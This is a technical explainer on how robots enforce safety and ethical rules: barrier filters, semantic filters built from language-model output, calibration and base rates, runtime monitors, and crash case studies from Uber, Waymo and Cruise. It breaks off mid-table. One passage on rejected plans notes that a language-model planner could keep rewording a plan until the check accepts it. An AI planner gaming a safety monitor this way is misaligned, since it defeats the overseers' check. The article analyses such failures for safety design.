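This makes the robot slower. At a measured distance of 1.5 metres, its highest safe speed falls from 1 m/s to 0.82 m/s.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof applies to the real robot only as far as the mathematical model of the robot is correct. Suppose a wet floor halves the robot's braking to 0.5 m/s². Its stopping distance from full speed doubles to 1 metre, and at 2 metres from the patient it has no margin left, although the filter calculates a margin of 0.5 metres. Hobbs and colleagues describe robust filters, which require the condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. If the designer assumed wet-floor braking at all times, the robot would start slowing 2.5 metres from the patient instead of 2. The filter would still fail on a floor more slippery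 than the designer had allowed for.

The estimate of the robot's state also has to be correct. If the classifier doesn't detect the patient, the filter has no distance to put into the formula. Some filters add a margin for measurement error, but a margin does not help when the patient is missing from the data.

The robot also needs enough control over the margin. The formula for ḣ treats the patient as stationary. If the robot has stopped exactly 1 metre away and someone pushes the patient's trolley 10 centimetres towards it, h becomes −0.1. Braking cannot restore the margin because the robot has already stopped. It would have to reverse, which requires free space behind it.

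Finally, the robot has to start in the safe set, but an ethical rule can begin to apply when the robot is already outside it. Suppose the robot is standing 0.7 metres from a patient when a nurse starts a treatment. The rule now applies and h is −0.3. The filter requires the robot to back away at 0.6 m/s immediately, but the robot needs 0.6 seconds to reach that speed, so no available command satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases, although a backup such as stopping can itself be unsafe. The executive could prevent this by sending the filter advance notice of the treatment.

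### Which ethical rules have a margin

A rule fits this framework if a designer can express it as a number that the robot can measure and that its motor commands can change quickly enough. Several rules for a hospital robot do:

| Rule | Margin h | What the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stay 1 metre from patients under treatment | d − 1 − v²/(2a) | Distance, speed and treatment status |
| Drive at no more than 0.3 m/s at night | 0.3 − v | Speed and time of day |
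| Never press on a person with more than a set force | Maximum force − current force | A force sensor and a model of how motion changes the force |
| Stay out of the isolation room | Distance to the doorway − v²/(2a) | Speed, a map and the robot's position on it |

The filter cannot check consent itself, because no sensor measures whether a patient has understood and agreed to something, and a patient can withdraw consent with a single word. The filter can enforce a forbidden zone around the bed, but only after a person, such as a nurse, or another component has recognised and recorded that the patient does not want the robot nearby.

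Deception is difficult to prevent in the fast control loop because the same movement can be honest or misleading. In Vanderelst and Winfield's shell game, a robot pointed to either the correct button or the wrong one. A filter on distance, speed or force would have allowed both gestures because they were physically harmless.

Unfair treatment may not show in any single movement. If the robot always served one group of patients last, each delivery could still satisfy every rule in the table. A designer could measure fairness by, for example, the difference between two groups' average waiting times, but a motor command that lasts 0.02 seconds has almost no effect on that difference. The planner can control the difference because it sets the order of deliveries.

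Kim and colleagues similarly note that a physical filter cannot infer when the context makes handing over a knife dangerous. The filter could limit the knife's speed and distance from people, but it has no information about whether the person reaching for the knife is a surgeon or a confused patient.

Conditions of the form h ≥ 0 also suit prohibitions better than obligations, because they describe what must never happen. Some obligations can be rewritten in this form. "Deliver the medicine by 10:30" becomes a margin if h is the time remaining minus the time the journey needs. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this kind of check to high-level commands, testing whether a command would still allow the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. According to the paper, earlier filters focused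 mainly on the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions. A mission-level check belongs near the planner. Hobbs and colleagues likewise describe a design for unmanned aircraft with a separate monitor at each layer, from mission planning down to flight stability.

### Constraints from a language model

Some everyday rules have a clear geometric form. For example, a robot should not carry a cup of water over a laptop, but it may carry a dry sponge there. Writing such a rule for every pair of objects would take too long, so Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used a language model to supply the rules and a barrier filter to enforce them on a robot arm. They call the combination a semantic safety filter.

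It works in four steps:

1. Software builds a 3D map of the scene from about 50 to 200 camera images with depth measurements, then separates and labels the objects.
2. For each object, the system prompts GPT-4o about the item the robot is holding. The prompts cover 12 spatial relationships, such as "above", "under" and "around". The system repeats each of these prompts and takes the majority answer. Further prompts cover whether the robot should be cautious near the object and whether it may rotate the item.
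3. The system turns each unsafe relationship into a shape. For "above the laptop", it extends the laptop's outline upwards beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth surface around the result. A function g equals 1 on this surface and is greater outside it, so the margin is h = g − 1.
4. The filter finds the nearest joint velocities that keep the gripper outside all these shapes, avoid collisions and respect the arm's limits. It does this 45 times a second.

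The language model has no role in the fourth step, so its slow responses do not delay the control loop.

Brunke and colleagues account for caution by changing α. In one demonstration, they replaced α(h) = h² with α(h) = h²/4, so the gripper could use up its margin only a quarter as fast. They treated rotation differently, by adding a penalty for tilting to the quantity the filter minimises. When the robot held a cup of water, this reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75%. Because the penalty only discourages tilting, the filter does not guarantee that the cup stays upright.

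In the main experiment, a person steered the arm by remote control. The team compared the semantic filter with no filter and with an ordinary filter that enforced only geometric constraints, such as avoiding collisions. They tested eight combinations of scene and held object, with five trajectories for each. The table gives the average share of time steps that violated any constraint in the five combinations where the ordinary filter was not enough.

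| Objects in the scene | Held object | No filter | Geometric filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Lit candle | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

In the other three combinations, such as a dry sponge near books, the geometric filter also had no violations.

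The filter committed zero violations on a real arm, but these were counted against constraints that the language model had supplied, so the result doesn't show that the constraints were right. Brunke and colleagues tested the constraints separately, against a list of more than 50 that they considered correct. When they prompted for one relationship at a time, the model found 99% of the correct constraints, but only 60% of those it proposed were on the list. When they asked for all the constraints at once, the figures fell to 78% and 29%. Prompting for one relationship at a time therefore missed very few constraints but forbade some harmless movements, which is usually safer than allowing harmful ones. The team adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation dataset, so it may do worse in unfamiliar settings.

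The researchers also used the filter in a real kitchen with learned controllers for five transport tasks. It stopped the robot from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. In a user study, people steered the arm to move a bottle, and the filter did not slow them down, at least in this task. They completed 132 transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it, and violations fell from 5% of the time to none.

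The scenes were static apart from the object the robot was carrying. If someone put a laptop on the table after the mapping, the filter would have no constraint for it. A hospital ward would be harder, since people move. Kim and colleagues' untested proposal for a robot carrying a hot pan near a child would extend the idea to a moving hazard.

Rules about conversation can't be expressed as geometric regions for a filter to avoid. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) borrow the idea of a separate runtime check but use a second model instead of geometry. One model drafts a response, and an observer model compares it with written constraints and can block it, request another or redirect the conversation. They applied the system to small talk, autism therapy at home and calming tense situations in schools.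 They explain that it can't give an absolute guarantee because the state of a conversation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into measurable criteria. The observer has more time than a motor filter because a robot can pause for a second before it speaks.

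## What happens to a constraint when the sensors are wrong?

A robot that follows its rules correctly can still approach a patient during treatment if its evidence is wrong.

### A threshold on certainty

Arkin's design for armed robots handles doubtful evidence with a rule that the robot may not fire at a target when its certainty λ about that target is below a threshold τ. Someone sets τ for every class of target, such as combatants, before each mission.

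After that comparison, the number has no further effect. The evidence generator records that the robot has identified the target, and the governor's algorithm treats a target that barely passed the same as one that is almost certain.

A behaviour gives no response below its threshold, so a high threshold makes the robot safer only when no response is the safer outcome. This is true of a behaviour that fires a weapon, since the robot holds fire when it gets no response. But a behaviour that keeps the hospital robot away from patients needs a low threshold, because with τ at 0.9 it would not respond to someone who was 85% likely to be a patient.

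Arkin's group stated the major assumption that robots can identify targets accurately and measure their own uncertainty despite the confusion of battle. They left the method of calculating λ to later work.

Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that sensors can detect something that resembles a person, but cannot tell combatants from civilians when both wear ordinary clothes, or recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. He thinks better sensors would not be enough, because the laws of war do not define "civilian" precisely enough for a programmer to encode.

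Arkin also lists this kind of recognition among the unsolved problems, so the two agree about the technology of the time. But he expects robots to eventually do better than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when certainty is low. It may also carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that works through walls, and combine more sources of information than a person could. Arkin judges robots against human conduct, and he cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants.

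That survey measured misconduct, so it does not show how often soldiers misidentify people. Radar may reveal someone behind a wall, but not whose side they are on. Arkin's point about holding fire is stronger, because it applies even to a robot with poor sensors. However, it requires λ to be low whenever the robot is likely to be wrong, because a robot that is mistaken but 99% certain will still fire.

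### Choosing the threshold

A designer can derive τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. For the hospital robot, let λ be the probability that the person ahead is not a patient under treatment. If the robot continues, it does harm with probability 1 − λ, at a cost of C_harm. If it stops, the stop is needless with probability λ, at a cost of C_stop. Continuing has the lower expected cost when

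(1 − λ) × C_harm < λ × C_stop

which rearranges to

λ > C_harm / (C_harm + C_stop)

If harm is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 0.99, so the robot should stop whenever there is more than a 1% chance that the person is under treatment.

Anyone who sets τ makes a moral judgement, even if they never write down a cost. In an armed robot, lowering τ from 0.99 to 0.9 implies that wrongly killing someone is 9 times as bad as letting a legitimate target go, down from 99 times. Because Arkin's thresholds are specific to each mission, a person could make this change without editing the laws of war in the robot's memory.

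The formula works only if λ is calibrated, meaning that the classifier is right in 99% of the cases where it outputs 0.99. Suppose it is right in only 90% of them. If one needless stop counts as a loss of 1, continuing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 99 = 9.9, while stopping has an expected loss of 0.9. The robot still continues because it uses 0.99 in the formula.

A classifier can also lose its calibration when it is used in a new place. Suppose engineers calibrate it across a whole hospital, where 0.5% of the people it classifies are under treatment, and then use it on a ward where 5% are. Even if it distinguishes patients from other people as well as before, an output of 0.99 that someone is not under treatment now corresponds to a true probability of only about 0.90.

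Robots that run on large neural networks make this harder to check. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration among the open problems for such robots. A standard way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but this takes too much computing when the networks are so large. Engineers also rarely have access to the training data, so they cannot easily tell which situations are unfamiliar to the model.

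### When protected people are rare

Even a good classifier causes many needless stops if few of the people the robot encounters need protection. In this invented example, the hospital robot encounters 10,000 people, of whom 50 are under treatment. Its classifier detects 98% of those 50 and raises a false alarm for 5% of everyone else.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under treatment | 49 | 1 | 50 |
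| Everyone else | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |

The robot stops about 547 times, and only 49 of those stops (9%) are justified. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, a tenth of its present level, for half the stops to be justified.

Under the cost formula, the robot should stop at every alarm, because the chance that the person is under treatment is then 9%, well above the 1% threshold for stopping. With the costs used earlier, the alarms and the one miss cost about 597 units in total, while ignoring every alarm would cost 50 × 99 = 4,950. But staff who watch the robot will see no reason for about ten in every eleven stops. They will want someone to make it less sensitive, and that person may not have calculated the cost of the extra misses.

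### Missing evidence

A rule interpreter commonly treats any statement absent from its evidence as false, and the effect depends on the rule. If the robot fails to recognise that someone is under treatment, its prohibition on driving close to them does not apply, and it can pass at any distance. If the robot must call a nurse when a patient falls but fails to recognise a fall, the obligation is not triggered and it does not call.

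In Arkin's governor, missing evidence can make the robot either safer or more dangerous. The weapon stays blocked without evidence for an obligation to fire. But if the drone's map had omitted the cemetery in the funeral scenario, the prohibition on attacking near cultural property would not have been triggered, and the governor would have moved on to its remaining tests.

A designer can reverse the default by rewriting the prohibition as "do not come within 1 metre of anyone unless there is evidence that they are not under treatment." The robot then keeps its distance when evidence is missing, although this includes keeping its distance from every visitor it cannot identify. The new wording still does not protect a person the robot has not detected, because the robot has no one to apply the rule to.

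Adding conditions to a prohibition makes the robot more likely to miss cases where it applies. "The person is a patient AND is under treatment" requires the robot to recognise both facts. If it detects each one 95% of the time, independently, it detects both about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and misses about 10% of cases. With a third such condition, it would miss about 14%. Extra conditions also reduce false alarms, because two independent false alarms at 5% each coincide 0.25% of the time. A designer who adds a second condition to stop the robot from bothering visitors may not notice that it now misses about twice as many patients.

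A separate check on the robot's actions may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose the controller fails to recognise 2% of patients under treatment. If the governor uses the same sensors and classifier, it misses the same patients, so both fail on 200 of every 10,000. If the governor had its own sensors and classifier, with the same miss rate but unrelated errors, both would fail on only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of patients, or 4 of every 10,000.

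Separate hardware does not guarantee unrelated errors. Two cameras both do badly in a dark corridor, and two networks may have been trained on the same pictures. If two systems each miss 2% of the time and their errors are independent, they fail together 0.04% of the time. If half of each system's misses come from a cause that affects both, that figure rises to about 1%.

### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 combined several of these problems. On the night of 18 March, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system reported no sensor failure, and it first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

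| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
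| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, the record of its earlier positions. But whenever the system changed the object's class, it discarded that history. It treated an unknown object as stationary and usually assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system kept discarding the record of her movement.

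The car's software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. A governor with the rule "do not drive at a pedestrian" would therefore have had no evidence that the rule applied. Her successive positions would have shown that she was about to enter the car's lane, even without the correct classification.

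The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away, travelling at 45 mph. It needed roughly 41 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the crash would have required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. The system treated this as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator during that second. She had been looking down, towards where she had put her phone, until about a second before impact. When the one-second delay ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was moving at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

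NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the delay to Uber's concern that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Real emergencies on public roads are so rare that most alarms from an immature system are likely to be false, which is an example of the base-rate problem. Uber made false alarms less harmful by making the car slower to respond to genuine ones, and relied on the operator to compensate for the slower response.

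The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking system, which had a separate radar and camera, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17, and in the other three it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph.

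These simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate how well the Volvo system would have performed. They still suggest that its main advantage was braking promptly, rather than detecting the danger earlier. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Uber's system then waited for most of the time that remained.

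After the crash, Uber kept the tracking history when an object's class changed, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber replayed the sensor data through the new software and reported that the software would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it already knew about. It told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, which leaves more time to react in an emergency.

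### Robotaxis and school buses

Federal records on Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, include errors of detection and interpretation. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers cars that drove into chains and gates. It attributes the collisions to how the system detected or responded to these objects.

The school-bus cases had a different cause. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off.

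NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars also had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and those cars drove on. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles and updated it so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

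By this account, the cars had already yielded to the bus when the error occurred. The false evidence was a prediction of what another driver intended to do, which no camera can measure directly. A governor that relied on the same prediction would have missed the error too.

Violations continued after Waymo updated the cars. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026, about two months after the update. The car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

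Asking a person is a sensible response to doubt, but the robot should treat the answer as further evidence and not as a fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car is 90% certain that the signals are active and that remote workers answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

With a threshold of 1%, the car should stay where it is. It could wait until its own sensors also detect that the arms have folded in, or ask a second person.

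On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so Waymo's original explanation may apply to only some of the incidents under review.

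### Wider margins and robust filters

The simplest remedy is to keep the robot further away than the rule requires. If errors in the measured distance are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an extra 30 centimetres covers all but about one reading in 740. The classifier produces five readings a second, so if the errors are independent, one falls outside the margin about every two and a half minutes. A single bad reading rarely matters if the next one corrects it, but a persistent error, such as one caused by a badly aligned sensor, can use up the whole margin.

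Adding a margin to the required distance also leaves the robot less room to pass. In the 3-metre corridor with a trolley along one wall, the hospital robot can pass up to 1.5 metres from the patient. If the rule requires 1 metre, the robot can still get through with a 30-centimetre margin, but with 60 centimetres it would have to find another route.

A measurement-robust barrier function builds the error into the safety filter's limit on the margin h and the motor command u. The filter has only a measured state, x̂, which may differ from the true one by up to ε. It therefore uses a stricter condition:

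ḣ(x̂, u) − (A + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

A and B both increase with ε. A allows for error in the margin and in how fast it is shrinking. B allows for error in the command's effect, so it matters more for stronger commands.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 1 m/s and measures its distance from the patient as 2 metres, with an error of up to 10 centimetres. The ordinary filter would let it keep its speed. A is 0.2, and B is zero because a distance error does not change how well the brakes work. The robust filter therefore makes the robot brake at 0.2 m/s².

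The guarantee holds only if ε is the largest possible error. An engineer can often get this figure for a laser rangefinder from its specifications, but a neural network has no such specification, and tests show only the largest error found so far. If the engineer chooses a very large ε to be safe, the condition may rule out every command. Neither this filter nor a wider margin corrects a wrong label, such as "visitor" for a patient.

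### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with wrong labels by letting the classifier give more than one. For the hospital robot, it works like this:

1. Engineers collect images of n people whose status the staff have confirmed.
2. They run the classifier on each image and calculate a score, 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the cutoff. Here δ is the error rate they are willing to accept.
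4. For each new person, the robot keeps every label whose score would be no higher than the cutoff.

The set of labels then includes the correct one with probability at least 1 − δ. If the set includes "under treatment", the robot applies the rule for that label, even if the set also includes "visitor".

This works with any classifier, even a badly calibrated one. Sinha and colleagues recommend research into such methods for large robot models because the methods make few assumptions and need little computation. The main assumption is that new people resemble those in the calibration images. A new type of hospital bed or a change of lighting can break this assumption, and so can an attacker. Sinha and colleagues give the example of someone editing warning signs out of a robot's camera images.

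The guarantee is also an average over everyone the robot meets. In the base-rate example, only 0.5% of people are under treatment, so a robot with δ set to 1% could miss all of them and still meet its 99% guarantee. The engineers should therefore calculate a separate cutoff from patients under treatment alone. For a 99% guarantee, they need at least 99 such patients, and with exactly 99 the cutoff is the worst score among them. Finding 99 would take about 19,800 encounters. The new cutoff would also put "under treatment" in more people's sets, so the robot would stop more often.

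### Checking several possible states

A robot can also keep a list of what might be true and allow an action only if it is acceptable in every case. If Uber's system had kept "a person crossing the road" as a possibility from the first detection, it could have slowed the car without waiting for the classifier to settle on a label. This method works reliably only if the list includes what is actually happening. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so a check limited to the possibilities they had considered might also have failed.

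This is the only one of these remedies that covers people the sensors cannot yet detect. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that she got out of a queued car and hurried across the road between it and the vehicle in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her. The NTSB reports that she had minor injuries.

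A rule about possible pedestrians, not just visible ones, could have limited the car's speed beside the queue before the pedestrian came into view. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph, even if it reacts instantly, and 1.4 metres from 10 mph. But under such a rule the car has to crawl past every line of stopped vehicles, nearly all of which have nobody hidden behind them. If the rule covers every conceivable danger, the robot cannot move at all, so someone has to set another threshold for which possibilities are too unlikely to count, and this also requires good probabilities.

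### Looking again

Arkin's group suggested that a robot whose certainty is below the threshold could act to become more certain, for example by moving to get a better view. A second look helps only if it doesn't repeat the errors of the first. A patient hidden by a blanket looks much the same a fifth of a second later, but may be easy to recognise from the other side of the bed.

The designer also has to decide what to do when the two looks disagree. With the miss rate of 2% and the false alarm rate of 5% from the base-rate example, and independent errors, the choice is as follows:

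| Robot stops if | Patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The first look raises an alarm | 2% | 5% |
| Either of two looks raises an alarm | 0.04% | 9.75% |
| Both looks raise an alarm | 3.96% | 0.25% |

Checking again takes time, and what the robot does during that time matters as much as the result. Uber's one-second delay also allowed a second check, but the car travelled about 19 metres in that time. At full speed, the hospital robot moves 60 centimetres while its classifier produces three more results. If it slows to 0.3 m/s at the first alarm, it moves only 6 centimetres per further result, and a false alarm delays the delivery by a few seconds.

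## How can timing, fallbacks and gaps between layers defeat a constraint?

A hospital robot with accurate sensors and correct rules can still end up beside a patient under treatment. Its planner, executive and reactive loop run at different speeds and exchange information only at certain moments, so one layer may apply a rule that another layer's later action breaks. When a check blocks an action, the robot needs a fallback, which can also hurt people.

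### Approvals that outlast their evidence

Suppose a patient is waiting on a trolley 2.5 metres ahead of the robot. Nobody is treating them, so the planner approves a route that passes close by. A tenth of a second later, a nurse starts changing the patient's dressing and records the treatment. The next plan comes 2 seconds after the first. By then the robot has travelled 2 metres at full speed and needs the remaining half metre to stop. To stay a metre away from the patient, it would have had to start braking one second after the approval.

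A robot can violate a constraint even if the planner was right when it approved the route and the motors followed the plan, because the evidence behind the plan may be out of date. If each plan takes 2 seconds to compute and the planner starts the next one immediately, the evidence is 2 seconds old when the robot starts to follow a plan and 4 seconds old when the next plan replaces it.

A designer can give each approval an expiry time, counted from the moment the sensors collected the evidence. When the approval expires, the reactive loop brakes. If the planner has checked everyone within 2.5 metres and the robot has to stop 1 metre short of anyone whose status changes, the expiry time T has to satisfy

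vT + v²/(2a) ≤ 2.5 − 1

At 1 m/s, an approval can last at most 1 second. Since the planner produces a plan only every 2 seconds, the robot would drive for a second, brake for a second and start again. For an approval to last the full 2 seconds, the robot would have to slow to 0.64 m/s.

The executive can instead renew the approval several times a second by retesting only the facts it depended on, such as "nobody is treating the patient on the trolley". This takes less computation, but the planner has to list those facts with each plan, and the executive won't retest any that the planner leaves out.

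Some monitors leave long gaps between tests while the robot is moving. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a robot's actions against a task contract. The contract contains invariants, which must always hold, guards, which must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions, which must never become true. The monitor tests guards before each action, invariants after it, and abort conditions both times. If "drive to bed 7" counts as one action and takes 20 seconds, the robot could pass too close to a patient on the way, at half a metre for example, and still be at a permitted distance at both tests. Dividing the journey into shorter actions would shorten the time between tests.

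### Reflexes that bypass the check

In the 3-metre corridor, the planner has approved a route that passes 1.3 metres from a patient under treatment. A visitor steps out of a doorway on the right, and within 0.02 seconds obstacle avoidance steers the robot left, so that it passes 0.6 metres from the patient. The planner applied the rule only to its planned route, which did not include the swerve. The same thing can happen when a robot backs away after a collision or someone drives it by remote control.

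The remedy is a final check that every command from any component must pass before it reaches the motors. Engineers can look for forgotten paths around the check by disconnecting its output. If any component can still turn the wheels, another path exists. They must repeat the test after each upgrade, because a new docking system or joystick may add its own connection to the motors.

A final check can also block the reflex that would have prevented an accident. If the visitor is 0.3 metres ahead and the check blocks the swerve, the robot can only brake, and it hits the visitor at about 0.63 m/s. Swerving would have broken the rule about the patient but touched no one. Removing a path altogether also removes the protection it provided. Uber, for example, had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking in its Tempe test car.

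### Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Suppose the ward adds a second rule to protect patients' sleep: the robot may spend at most 10 minutes in any hour within 2 metres of the same patient. A check that examines one action at a time would allow six 2-minute deliveries to one patient in an hour, because each is under the limit, although together they take 12 minutes.

To enforce this rule, a monitor has to keep track of the time the robot has already spent near the patient. Before each visit, it adds the expected duration to that time and compares the total with 10 minutes. It also has to reserve enough time for the robot to leave, because the robot is still near the patient while it drives away.

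How the monitor tracks the robot's time near the patient affects what the rule permits. If the monitor resets its total at the start of each hour, the robot can stay from 9:50 to 10:10 without exceeding the 10-minute limit in either hour. A rolling window prevents this, but the monitor has to store when each visit began and ended. It also has to keep its total through a restart. If two robots serve the ward and keep separate totals, the patient may have a robot nearby for 20 minutes an hour.

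The monitor also has to recognise the same patient on each visit. If the robot tracks beds and someone moves the patient to another bed, the total starts again from zero. Tracking patients instead solves this but requires a record of who was where and when, which the hospital may have good reasons not to keep.

### Plans that the check keeps rejecting

A planner and a check can also get stuck repeating the same proposal and rejection. Suppose the planner's map shows a 3-metre corridor with room to pass the trolley, but the check has newer evidence that a linen cart reduces the clearance to 0.9 metres. The check rejects the route without giving the planner a reason, so the planner solves the same problem again and finds the same best route. At one plan every 2 seconds, the check rejects 600 plans during a 20-minute treatment, and the robot never tries the service corridor.

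If the check returns its reason, such as "clearance at the trolley is 0.9 metres and the rule requires 1 metre", the planner can mark that stretch as closed and find another route. In the system that Obi and colleagues describe, a verifier tests each plan before the robot moves, and its violation records identify the step, the action and the condition that failed. After a set number of failed repairs, the system rejects the task. This ends the loop, but someone then has to find out that the delivery was not made and arrange another.

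The planner also has to store the reasons for earlier refusals. Suppose using the main corridor would break the rule on patients, and using the service corridor would break a rule against blocking a fire exit. A planner that uses only the latest reason will alternate between the two corridors, much as Winfield's e-puck turned back and forth between the two robots it could have saved. But if the planner keeps every reason indefinitely, the main corridor will stay closed after the treatment has ended. Refusals therefore need expiry times, as approvals do.

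Giving the planner a reason for rejecting its plan helps only if the planner can represent that reason. A route planner can use a clearance in metres, but it may be unable to use "the patient's family asked for privacy". A language model can read such a reason, but it could respond by rewording the plan until the check accepts it.

### When stopping does harm

Many designs assume that blocking an action leaves everyone at least as safe as before. This is nearly always true for a wheeled robot in an empty corridor.

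A check that stops the robot when a treatment begins can fail in a narrow corridor. If the robot stops in the 1.4-metre gap between the trolley and the linen cart, its half-metre-wide body leaves at most 0.9 metres, too little for a bed 1 metre wide. Staff rushing a patient to surgery would have to move the robot first.

Robot arms have similar problems. An arm that loses power while lifting a patient may drop them, or leave them hanging if it has brakes. If a gripper has closed on someone's finger, stopping it keeps the finger trapped, and a check that blocks all further movement prevents the gripper from opening.

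Walking robots are the clearest case of a fallback causing harm, because they need power to stay upright. If a safety system cuts power to a humanoid 1.6 metres tall standing 1 metre from a patient under treatment, as the rule allows, the robot can fall onto the patient. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would be moving at nearly 7 m/s when it reached the floor. A controlled stop, in which the robot keeps its balance or kneels, avoids the fall but needs a working battery and balance controller, either of which may be the part that has failed.

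No international safety standard yet covers such machines in factories and warehouses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The draft covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to ISO's proposal for the project, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of robots moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not address industrial workplaces.

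In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft that had gone out for consultation, so its requirements can still change. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* quotes Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3. She said work formally began in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and the group aimed to publish in about May 2028. She also said the standard has to consider new hazards, including falls after a loss of power. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

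The standard would not apply to a walking robot on a hospital ward. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and ISO gives medical robots as an example of what it leaves out. For robots in other settings, ISO refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her during a manoeuvre meant to make the situation safer. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and filed Exponent's redacted analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). Times in the table are relative to the moment the taxi hit her.

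| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.3 | The taxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts sending braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
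| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
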